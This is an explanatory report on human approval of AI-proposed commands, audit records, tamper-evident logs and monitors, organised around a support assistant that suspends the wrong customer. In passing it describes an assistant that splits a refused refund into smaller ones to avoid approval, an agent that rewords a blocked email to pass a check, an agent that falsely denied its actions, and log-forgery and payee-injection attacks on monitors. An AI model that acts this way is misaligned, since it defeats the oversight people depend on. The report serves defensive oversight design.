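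Defenders of rules have good but incomplete replies to this objection. When the default is to deny, a forgotten permission blocks work instead of causing damage. Cedar's analysis can find rules that contradict each other, but not a refund limit that was set to $1,000 when it should have been $100. AWS also lets customers run a temporal rule in a log-only mode, which records the rule's results without enforcing them. A firm could compare those results with decisions its staff have already made.

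A fixed rule makes the same mistake every time, which makes its errors easier to audit. If someone discovers that the refund limit was $1,000 when it should have been $100, the firm can apply the corrected rule to every recorded command and list the refunds that should not have gone through. This works only if the log kept the values that the rule used. If a model had judged each refund separately, correcting one decision would not show which of the others were wrong, and someone would have to review them all.

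## Human approval of proposed commands

A policy rule that returns "ask" leaves the decision to a person. Whether the support worker notices that the command names Martin Keller instead of Martin Berg depends on what the screen shows and how many similar screens the worker has already clicked through that day.

Developers who review the grammar, which is what DBA Labs means by "reviewable", can take an afternoon over it, and anything they fix stays fixed for every later command. An approver sees one finished command, usually in the middle of other work. The two reviews catch different errors:

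| Error | Review of the grammar | Review of each command |
|---|---|---|
| The language includes a DELETE USER command that nobody needs | yes | only once the assistant tries to use it |
| NOTIFY BILLING halts all of a customer's payments | yes, if developers also read the code behind it | only if the screen shows the effect |
| The username belongs to the wrong Martin | no | yes, if the screen shows who it is |
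| The model made up the reason | no | yes, if the approver knows what the user asked for |
| The assistant repeats a refund that already went through | no | only if the screen shows the earlier refund |

### What the approver needs to see

A poor approval screen for Keller's suspension looks like this:

```
The assistant wants to run:
SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Refuse]
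```

An approval prompt can be accurate and still be misread. A worker who has been thinking about Martin Berg for ten minutes will read `martin` as Berg, even if the command refers to another Martin. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command without its effects. In one case, the agent asked permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

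A better screen would show:

```
You asked:   "Suspend Martin's account over the chargeback risk"
Command:     SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;
Customer:    Martin Keller, no disputed charges
Warning:     the file you have open is Martin Berg's (mberg)
Change:      active → suspended; Keller can't log in
Billing:     receives no message
Undo:        a supervisor can lift the suspension, but Keller
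             stays locked out until then

[Approve once]   [Refuse]   [Choose another customer]
```

The harness supplies the user's own words and the name of the open file. The command appears in canonical form, the customer's details come from the accounts database, and the change comes from a dry run. Developers write the line about undoing the command once for each kind of command. The model writes none of the explanation, because a model that has confused the two Martins would say the command suspends the one with the disputed charges when it would actually suspend the other.

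Much of this layout comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which recommends quoting the user's original instruction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect, and letting the reviewer check each statement against recorded events. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action.

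### How often people notice a wrong command

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen affects reviewers' decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an imaginary agent, half of them unsafe, with 20 volunteers using each of four screens. In one example, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks ordinary unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

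| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The researchers cared most about the last step, but its effect is the least certain. The estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

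Studies of generated database queries are less encouraging. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024) asked 97 students with no programming background to judge whether 30 SQL queries from a small model were correct. The students recognised 70% of the correct queries and 48% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60%, compared with 57% for accepting every query without reading it.

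Knowing SQL may not be enough to catch a wrong query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), ten people answered questions using queries drafted by GPT-4o, which they could check and edit, while ten others wrote their own. Those using GPT-4o were 31% faster but got 46% of answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without an error and returned a believable table.

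People who supervise computer-using agents miss similar problems. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. After failing to find the youth price in six attempts, the agent estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the errors that passed the checks, and stayed confident when they did.

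If a command is valid but would suspend the wrong customer, the parser and the policy rules will already have let it through without flagging an error. This is the best argument for the warning line on the second screen, which makes the mismatch visible.

Supervision sometimes works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs when they were supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page, which is a reason to put the relevant facts next to the approval button.

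### Whether a paraphrase helps

In a study by Rai and colleagues, plain-language explanations doubled the time people spent reviewing queries without making their judgments more accurate. One group saw a step-by-step account of each query in ordinary English, along with the model's confidence, and caught 45% of the wrong queries. A group that saw only the confidence score caught 49%, a negligible difference.

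*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) tested three kinds of help on 26 people, and Ipeirotis and Zheng report that none significantly beat editing the query directly. They also report that SQLucid, a tool that links each part of the explanation to the query and lets users edit it, raised accuracy to 85% in a study of 30 people, compared with 56% and 67% for two older tools.

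An explanation can also give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

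A paraphrase may not help a reviewer much because it usually adds no facts. "Suspend Martin's account because of the chargeback risk" accurately restates the command but could refer to either Martin. "Suspend Martin Keller, who has no disputed charges" is more useful because it includes facts the software looked up. A formal command interface makes this second kind of description easy to produce, since a fixed template can take the operation from the parse tree and the name from the database. None of these studies tested such templates on short commands, so their benefit is a reasonable guess.

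### Approval as a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, and so might a user who wasn't reading at all. Telling these users apart requires planting commands that are known to be bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

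Anthropic had an interest in these figures, because it published them to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Even so, their results differ sharply from those in Hossain and colleagues' study, where volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the worst screen. Those volunteers had no other work to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Real approvers' situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad command among many harmless ones.

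Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Among the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. In the study's baseline interface, that button granted unrestricted use of the tool. On the poor screen above, one click on it would let the assistant suspend any customer from then on.

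A recorded approval shows an auditor that someone approved the command, but not that they reviewed it carefully. A firm that relies on approvals as a safeguard, or has a legal duty of human oversight, could test its reviewers by mixing harmless commands that they should refuse with the real ones and counting how many they refuse.

### Binding an approval to one command

Even a careful approval is worth little if the software can spend it on something else. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a text and that changes if any character of the text changes. When the worker approves a refund to Martin Berg, the execution layer stores a record like this:

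```
command:     REFUND USER 'mberg' AMOUNT 80 ;
hash:        9f2c...
approved by: the support worker, 14:20
expires:     14:35
uses left:   1
```

Before running a command, the execution layer computes the hash of the text it is about to run and compares it with the hash stored with the approval. It refuses to run the command if the hashes differ, or if the approval has expired or has no uses left. Changing an amount in the command would change the hash. An extra space would too, so the hash has to be computed from the command's canonical form.

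The hash covers only the text of the command, so it doesn't reflect changes elsewhere, such as somebody else refunding Berg at 14:25. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties each approval to the current state, so a change to the state, the target or a value cancels the approval.

A limit of one use turns out to be harder to enforce than it sounds. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that software can execute one approval several times when an agent retries or restarts after a crash. The finding comes from Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. In the refund example it would happen like this:

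1. The worker approves the refund, and the software issues a token that is good for one use.
2. The refund goes through, but a network fault loses the confirmation.
3. The model sees no result, assumes that the refund failed and asks for it again.
4. The software finds that the worker approved this refund and issues a *new* token, also good for one use.
5. Berg receives $160.

Each token did its job. The software was counting the uses of tokens when it should have been counting the uses of the approval.

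Xu and colleagues ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. The models requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover to another agent or a restart. These rates cover only runs in which something had already gone wrong, so they don't mean that four in ten approvals execute twice. When a model repeated a request, though, software that tracked only tokens always issued a new one.

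Their remedy is to create a lasting record, outside the model's reach, each time a person confirms an action. A repeated request uses the same record and creates no new permission. If Berg is later owed another $80, a new confirmation creates a new record. The record moves from "issued" to "prepared" just before the command runs, and to "committed" when the result arrives. If the software crashes between those last two states, it retries the command with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeat and return the earlier result without paying twice.

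This works only if the payment service supports such keys. Otherwise the record limits how often the command can start, but can't guarantee a single payment. *Beyond Approved Actions* takes a more cautious approach, in which the approval stays used up after a crash. Berg might then get no refund until somebody looks into it, but that seems better than risking a second refund when the service can't recognise repeats.

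The record also has to match equivalent requests that are written differently. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool cut the share of pairs that went unmatched from 13.9% to 0.9%. A small command language with one canonical form makes matching easier because it has fewer ways to request the same refund.

### Asking only about risky commands

If reviewers' attention runs out, the natural response is to ask them less often. For a rough calculation based on Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer who answers every prompt catches 5% of dangerous commands by the end of a long session, and one who sees only a few prompts catches 17% of the dangerous commands shown. If those few prompts include a share *s* of all dangerous commands, selective review catches 17% × *s* of the total, which is more than 5% when *s* is above about 29%. Even a mediocre ranking of commands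 by risk would therefore catch more than asking about everything, if people who see fewer prompts stay as alert as the testers were at the start.

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described risk-based screening as the only approach expected to combine low user fatigue with high security, and said that no product used it. Anthropic's auto mode, the default for many users since August, is close to this approach. An automatic check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the model usually tries another method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software can return to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

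The objection is that safety then depends entirely on the ranking, since nobody reviews a command marked as safe. When Xu and colleagues labelled tools that change things as read-only in their own system, unsafe actions ran in 9,302 of 9,584 test cases (97%), compared with none when the labels were correct. Anthropic's automatic check also missed 11% of the planted commands, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was ambiguous.

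Reversibility is also an unreliable basis for ranking commands. Someone who knew only Railway's dashboard would have marked deleting a volume as reversible. A suspension is reversible, so a ranking based only on reversibility would let the assistant lock Keller out without asking anyone. A single $80 refund looks minor, but a hundred of them total $8,000.

A formal command language makes this objection easier to answer but doesn't remove it. An interface with a dozen commands needs a risk table with a dozen rows, which developers can review along with the grammar and test against what each command does. The table can depend on arguments, for example by requiring approval for refunds above $200 or once the day's refunds total more than $1,000.

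The firm can also ask for approval when something suggests a mistake, even if the consequences would be small. Hossain and colleagues' monitor returns a separate verdict when it lacks the evidence to judge an action, and they suggest sending such actions to a person with a statement of what is missing. In the support office, the mismatch with the open file is one sign of a possible mistake, and a first name that fits two customers would be another. Either would require the worker to review Keller's suspension, even with suspensions at the bottom of the risk table.

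## What the audit record must contain and who writes it

Suppose the support worker misses the warning and approves the command, and the assistant suspends Martin Keller. A week later, Keller complains. To explain the mistake, an investigator needs to know that the worker had asked about the other Martin, that a rule had flagged the mismatch, and that the worker approved the command anyway. The audit record must contain these facts because the command does not. This record is the stored evidence of the assistant's proposals, the results of rule checks, people's decisions, and what the software executed.

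The purpose of an audit and its evidence is accountability, by which Nian and colleagues mean that somebody can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Auditability isn't enough, though, since a firm can keep a perfect record and still ignore Keller's complaint.

### Five questions about one suspension

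In the same paper, a defensible verdict has five parts, each of which depends on a different property of the record. The authors call these properties the five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Question in Keller's case | A record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the assistant do? | mentions a suspension but omits the username |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened before and after? | omits the approval and any earlier attempts |
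| Policy checkability | Did the suspension comply with the rules? | omits the open file, which the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who caused it? | names the assistant but not the worker |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the record? | sits in a table that any administrator can edit |

The first dimension has two measures because a log can look complete yet be nearly useless. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields preserved for each logged action. If a firm logs all 100 suspensions but keeps only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 20%.

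A system counts as auditable if seven such measures all reach thresholds that the deploying firm sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set them, and they haven't yet audited a deployed system on all five dimensions. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist.

### When a missing field makes a rule impossible to check

Checking a log against a rule can have three results: the firm complied, the firm violated the rule, or nobody can tell. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is decidable only if the log preserves every field the rule needs about the relevant steps. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable, however many entries there are.

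Take the rule that a person must approve any suspension of a customer whose file isn't open. Suppose the log keeps the username, the open file and the time of each suspension, but no approvals. Keller's entry reads:

```
10:42:32   SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;   open file: mberg
```

The log would contain this same entry whether the worker clicked "Approve once" or a bug skipped the approval screen, so nobody can tell from the log which happened.

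The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result. It is also slightly stricter than necessary. If the username had matched the open file, the rule would not have required an approval, and an auditor could have cleared the suspension without the missing field. The log is therefore inadequate only for suspensions where the username and file did not match, which are the ones that most need checking.

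A replay study shows what happens when software checks such a log anyway. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, took agent runs that three safety benchmarks had already recorded and checked them with MonPoly, a program that tests logs against rules in temporal logic. Their five general rules each required an approval before a risky type of action, such as a deletion or a payment. The logs had very little for those rules to work with:

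| Benchmark | Runs with an explicit approval | Real timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 0 of 6,899 | none |
| STAC | 6 of 483 | none |
| R-Judge | 2 of 571 | none |

The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, and MonPoly treated a missing approval as one that never happened. The rule "flag any payment without an approval" therefore flagged every payment. MonPoly flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On the banking tasks, where legitimate users also pay people, it flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

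These research datasets show that adding a field isn't always enough, though they don't measure how often firms fail to log approvals. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message at the start, so the user can't approve anything later. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose policy tells the agent to ask before changing anything, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%).

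Missing timestamps cause the same problem. In logs that the researchers wrote themselves, a rule required consent within the 24 hours before a data export. An export 12 hours after consent met the rule and one 48 hours after did not, though the actions were identical. A log that recorded only the order of events would not have shown the difference.

A firm should write "approval: not required" instead of leaving the approval field empty. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the step didn't happen or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open for logs in general.

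### A complete record

For Keller's suspension, the assembled record might look like this:

```
command:     2 of session 2093
request:     "Suspend Martin's account over the chargeback risk"
raw:         SUSPEND USER 'martin'  WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;
canonical:   SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;
grammar:     support-commands 3.2
model:       provider's full version name, temperature 0
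prompt:      support-assistant 41
principal:   support worker 118
context:     ticket 5521, open file mberg (both from the harness)
rule:        suspend-user 7: ask, username is not the open file
approval:    support worker 118, once; screen 12, warning visible
result:      martin active → suspended; no message to billing
times:       proposed 10:42:09, approved 10:42:31, executed 10:42:32 UTC
written by:  execution layer 5.4
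```

An auditor can see the mistake only from the request and the open file, because the remaining lines describe an ordinary suspension that an authorised person approved. Here the raw command differs from the canonical one only by an extra space, but keeping both lets the auditor check that the software didn't change the meaning when it rewrote the text. The grammar version lets the auditor rerun the same parser.

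The approval line includes the screen version because an approval means little unless the auditor knows what the approver could see. If the warning on screen 12 had been below the buttons, some of the blame would shift from the worker to whoever designed the screen.

The model and prompt versions matter mainly for finding other commands like this one. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which model version, prompt and settings were in use at the time, and who had approved that release. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across configuration files, release logs and email threads. They also want approvals and waivers for a release recorded as separate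 events. The support firm would then have a dated entry for the approval of prompt 41, and an investigator could check whether mistaken suspensions rose after that date.

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and a trust domain, which indicates how far to trust the data's origin. Their list leaves out the request and the versions of the model and prompt. That is reasonable for checking rules, which was their purpose, but the resulting record would not explain why the assistant chose the wrong Martin.

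The example has no line for the model's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also excludes reasoning from its format, because it varies between providers, it raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it. The format records the proposed action instead.

### Refused commands and retries

Keller's suspension was the second command of its session. The first was `SUSPEND USER 'martin' NOW ;`, which the parser rejected at the word NOW. That rejection is harmless, but other rejections change the meaning of what follows.

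Suppose the firm requires approval for refunds above $200. The assistant proposes `REFUND USER 'mberg' AMOUNT 300 ;` and the worker refuses. The assistant then proposes two refunds of $150, and both run without approval. A log of only completed actions would contain two ordinary refunds to Martin Berg. Only the refused command shows that these refunds got around the worker's refusal.

Nian and colleagues give a similar example with an email. A policy check blocks an agent's first draft, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the sent email can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or reworded the message to get it past the check.

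*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, requires the software to record a policy refusal before any execution could have taken place. An entry written afterwards can't prove that the check came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft requires the software to log the decision before every action that changes something outside the agent, and to log the outcome in a second entry. If the software crashes in between, an investigator will find a decision with no outcome and know to ask the payment provider whether the refund went through.

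The draft uses the outcome "success" with two meanings. In the entry before an action, it means that the software authorised the action, and in the entry afterwards, it means that the action worked. A report that counted every "success" as a suspension would therefore count most suspensions twice and include some that never happened.

### What existing formats keep

Many firms already collect traces of their AI systems with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* marks the model's name and the number of tokens as "Recommended", but the chat history, which includes the arguments of earlier tool calls, as "Opt-In". A developer who doesn't opt in may therefore be able to look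 up how many tokens Keller's suspension used, but not whom it suspended.

This is a sensible default for a tool that engineers use to find slow or broken calls, since chat histories are large and full of personal data. The format is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and version 1.41 required the tool's name in the span name, and the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026.

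Sharif's draft and the Agent Flight Recorder, by contrast, are formats for evidence. The draft is one person's proposal, without the backing of a standards body, and it expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it.

| What an auditor needs | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | opt-in | optional, as a hash | no field of its own |
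| The command's arguments | opt-in | as a hash | yes |
| Versions | model recommended | agent required, model optional | hashes of the agent's code and tools |
| Approval | no lasting record | optional field for human intervention | approver, time and prompt shown |
| Protection against changes | left to the storage system | hash chain, optional signatures | hash chain and outside anchoring |

None of the three would reliably preserve the one line that exposes the mistake in Keller's case. The Flight Recorder comes closest on most other points, but its "intent" field holds the model's proposed action instead of the person's request. A firm that adopts it should record the request as well.

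Shah and Kathrotia compared a fuller record with OpenTelemetry-style spans and a plain log of tool calls on 240 test runs, half of which had a planted fault. Checks based on the spans found 23.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 35.0% of the harmless runs, partly because the spans kept no lasting record of approvals. Checks based on the plain log found 16.7% of the faults and those based on the fuller record found 98.3%, both without false alarms. The researchers chose the faults and designed the fuller record, so the gap is probably wider than a firm would see. Several faults also involved an agent's long-term memory or the model server's cache, which a small support assistant may not have.

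### Why the execution layer has to write it

An assistant's account of what it did can be false, so asking for one is an unreliable way to produce a log, though it is the easiest. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done. A model's account can also be wrong without any sign of deception. In a long session, the harness may have replaced the early conversation with a summary. The model then no longer has the text of its first attempt and can only produce a plausible version of it.

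Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every entry to a store that the agent can't modify, because the model's account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. In the support system, the execution layer is the natural place to write these entries. It holds the exact text of the command, applies the rules and receives the result, so it can record all of this without relying on the model. A firm can still keep the model's explanation, provided the log labels it as the model's statement.

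Sharif's draft defines five trust levels by how well others can verify an agent's identity, and it allows an agent to write its own log only at the lowest two. Above that, a separate component should write the entries and sign them with its own key. In AGTP-LOG, a rival draft on the website of the internet standards body IETF (2026), the log's operator signs every entry so that an agent can't forge its own log.

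Even a record that the execution layer writes can contain text from an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flagged payments to anyone the log had not already listed as a known payee. The rule cut false alarms on one set of banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%. The researchers then planted a single line that listed the attacker as a known payee, and 94.0% of the payments the rule had flagged now passed. For a similar rule about email recipients, the figure was 99.0%. They fixed this by trusting a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. With that condition, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. In Keller's record, the note "both from the harness" likewise shows that the model didn't supply those values.

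The execution layer can also record its own actions incorrectly. If a bug drops a message to billing after the code has marked it as sent, the audit record will still show it as sent. Billing's inbox is better evidence, and an auditor should compare it with the audit record for at least a sample of commands. An action that bypasses the execution layer leaves no entry, and none of the protections below can reveal it.

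### Detecting changes to the log

The worker who approved Keller's suspension and the manager who chose the approval screen both have a motive to change the entries later. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. Level 1 is storage that only accepts additions, level 2 is hash chains, and level 3 is digital signatures, which Aegis uses.

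In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif's formula is:

previous_hash(N) = SHA-256( canonical( entry N − 1 ) )

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so its field is empty. With invented and shortened hashes, three entries about Keller would look like this:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
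|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rule returned "ask" for `martin` | none | a41c |
| 2 | worker 118 approved | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | account suspended | 7be0 | c95d |

If somebody changes entry 2 to "supervisor 7 approved", its hash changes to, say, 13f8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be0, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

Deleting entry 3 leaves no break in the chain, because entries 1 and 2 still match and no later entry shows that a third existed. The worker now appears to have approved a suspension that never ran. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, missing only the last.

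An even easier method, for someone who can rewrite the whole file, is to edit entry 2, put 13f8 into entry 3, and recompute every later hash. The chain is then consistent again. The tests can't have included this attack on the chain alone, because it would have succeeded at every position. The ranking from level 1 to level 2 is therefore right only if the firm adds the chain to storage that already prevents edits, since a chain in an ordinary file offers little protection against the people who run the server.

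Signatures prevent anyone without the private key from making such a rewrite. They don't reveal that entries are missing from the end of the log, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures. They also don't protect against the holder of the key, who can edit entries and sign them again. Nian and colleagues point out that a firm that starts signing after a dispute has begun can't prove that the log was intact until then.

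Sharif's draft adds a closing entry with the number of entries in the session and a combined hash. A missing closing entry is a warning sign, but it can also mean that the session crashed.

The remedy for all of these is to give the latest hash to somebody outside the firm's control, which is called anchoring. If an outside auditor received c95d at 11:00, the firm can no longer delete or change any of the three entries without causing a mismatch. Anchoring also exposes a firm that keeps two versions of its log and shows a different one to each auditor. Both versions can be internally consistent, and in the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues only anchoring revealed the second. Entries written after the last anchor are unprotected, so a firm that anchors hourly has up to an hour to rewrite them. Anchoring also doesn't ensure that entries are true, so an intruder who controls the recorder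 can write false entries from then on, and they will be anchored like any others.

To avoid sending out every hash, the Flight Recorder collects entries into batches, usually of 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left, the root of a Merkle tree. The root depends on every entry in the batch. To prove that Keller's suspension was in a batch of 100, the firm has to supply the entry and seven hashes, and the auditor never sees the other 99 entries.

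Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor the roots on a public blockchain, which lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. A timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time, is simpler if both sides accept it. For purely internal audits, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage enough. They don't test the blockchain against these alternatives. Emailing an auditor one hash every hour would probably work just as well for the support firm.

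The measured costs are small:

| Method | Typical time per entry | Size per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log without protection, in the Flight Recorder tests | 0.02 ms | 272 bytes |
| Full Agent Flight Recorder | 0.05 ms | 512 bytes |
| Shah and Kathrotia's records | 0.01 to 0.08 ms | 524 bytes on average |
| Agent Audit Trail with signatures | about 2 ms | 800 to 2,000 bytes |

The last row comes from a March 2026 version of the draft, in which Sharif cites but does not describe benchmarks on ordinary hardware. In the Flight Recorder, the entry that completes a batch can take about 30 ms, because the software then prepares and signs the anchor. Anchoring 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the researchers assumed. If the support firm runs 10,000 commands a day with three entries each,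 it needs about 15 megabytes of storage a day with the Flight Recorder's format, or up to 60 with Sharif's. These sizes mostly cover hashes and identifiers, so full conversations would take more. Cost is therefore not a good reason to leave a log unprotected.

### Privacy and deletion

Privacy is a better reason to log less. Keller's record contains a customer's username, a suspicion about that customer's payments and a worker's mistake. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can in some circumstances require a firm to erase their data, but a tamper-evident log is designed to reveal erasure.

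Sharif keeps personal data out of the log by recording only hashes of the inputs, outputs and arguments in each entry. A firm that needs the originals must keep them in a separate store with restricted access. An auditor who has lost access to that store can confirm that a given command matches the hash, but can't recover the command from the hash.

A plain hash hides almost nothing in a small command language. The draft's claim that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the content is true of long, unpredictable text, but not of these commands. With 1,000 users and a fixed list of reasons, the suspension language has only 12,000 possible commands, few enough for developers to test in two minutes. Anyone with a copy of the log can also hash all 12,000 on a laptop in less than a second and look for the match.

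Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. The firm computes each hash with a secret key, so an outsider can't test guesses, but equal values still produce equal hashes that software can count and compare. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing is safer but prevents those comparisons.

The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each entry with its own key. If an auditor is investigating three commands out of a thousand, the firm can hand over only those three keys. Destroying an entry's key would leave the chain untouched, but it wouldn't erase the entry, because the software can derive the key again from the key for the batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the firm has to destroy or replace the batch key material, and they don't claim that doing so would satisfy the GDPR. The batch key comes from a master secret, so the firm has to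 deal with that too. A separate random key for each customer would make erasure simpler, since destroying Keller's key would make Keller's entries unreadable, including in every backup.

With Sharif's method, the firm replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's identifier, time and hash, so the next link in the chain can still be checked against the stored hash. The tombstone also states when and why the entry was deleted. The sample tombstone has no field for the person who authorised the deletion. A firm should add one, because a manager could otherwise delete an embarrassing approval and give a privacy request as the reason. The draft also recommends keeping a fingerprint of the erased content where one exists. If the content was a short command, someone might be able to guess it from the fingerprint, and the erasure would have failed.

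Some fields can hold less personal data from the start if a customer number replaces a name and a fixed reason code replaces free text. The user's original request is harder to reduce. It may mention an illness or a lost job, and software that redacts names would also remove the word "Martin". A firm could encrypt requests and delete them after, say, 90 days, subject to any legal retention period, while keeping the rest of the record for years. If Keller complains on day 91, the record will show who approved the suspension and that the username didn't match the open file, but nobody will be able to check what the worker had asked for.

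## Reconstructing what happened and why

When Martin Keller complains about being locked out, an investigator has to find out what happened to the account and why. Someone will probably suggest "replaying" the session. Engineers use that word for three different operations, only one of which involves the model.

| Operation | Does the model run? | Do commands run? | What an investigator can learn |
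|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the recorded commands to a saved state | no | yes, on a copy | whether the commands account for the current state |
| Run the model again on its saved inputs | yes | at most as a dry run | how often the model writes this command from this input |
| Read back the recorded results | no | no | what each part of the system received and returned |

### Rebuilding the accounts from the commands

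Applying recorded commands to a saved state relies on what programmers call event sourcing. The software keeps every change to the accounts in order, so it can work out the current state instead of only storing it. If S₀ is the starting state, c₁ to cₙ are the recorded commands, and *apply* is the code that carries out one command, then:

Sₙ = apply( … apply( apply(S₀, c₁), c₂ ) … , cₙ )

Suppose last night's backup shows both Martins active and no refunds, and the log contains two commands since then:

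| State | Command just applied | Keller | Berg | Refunded to Berg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₀ | none | active | active | $0 |
| S₁ | `SUSPEND USER 'martin' WITH REASON 'chargeback risk' ;` | suspended | active | $0 |
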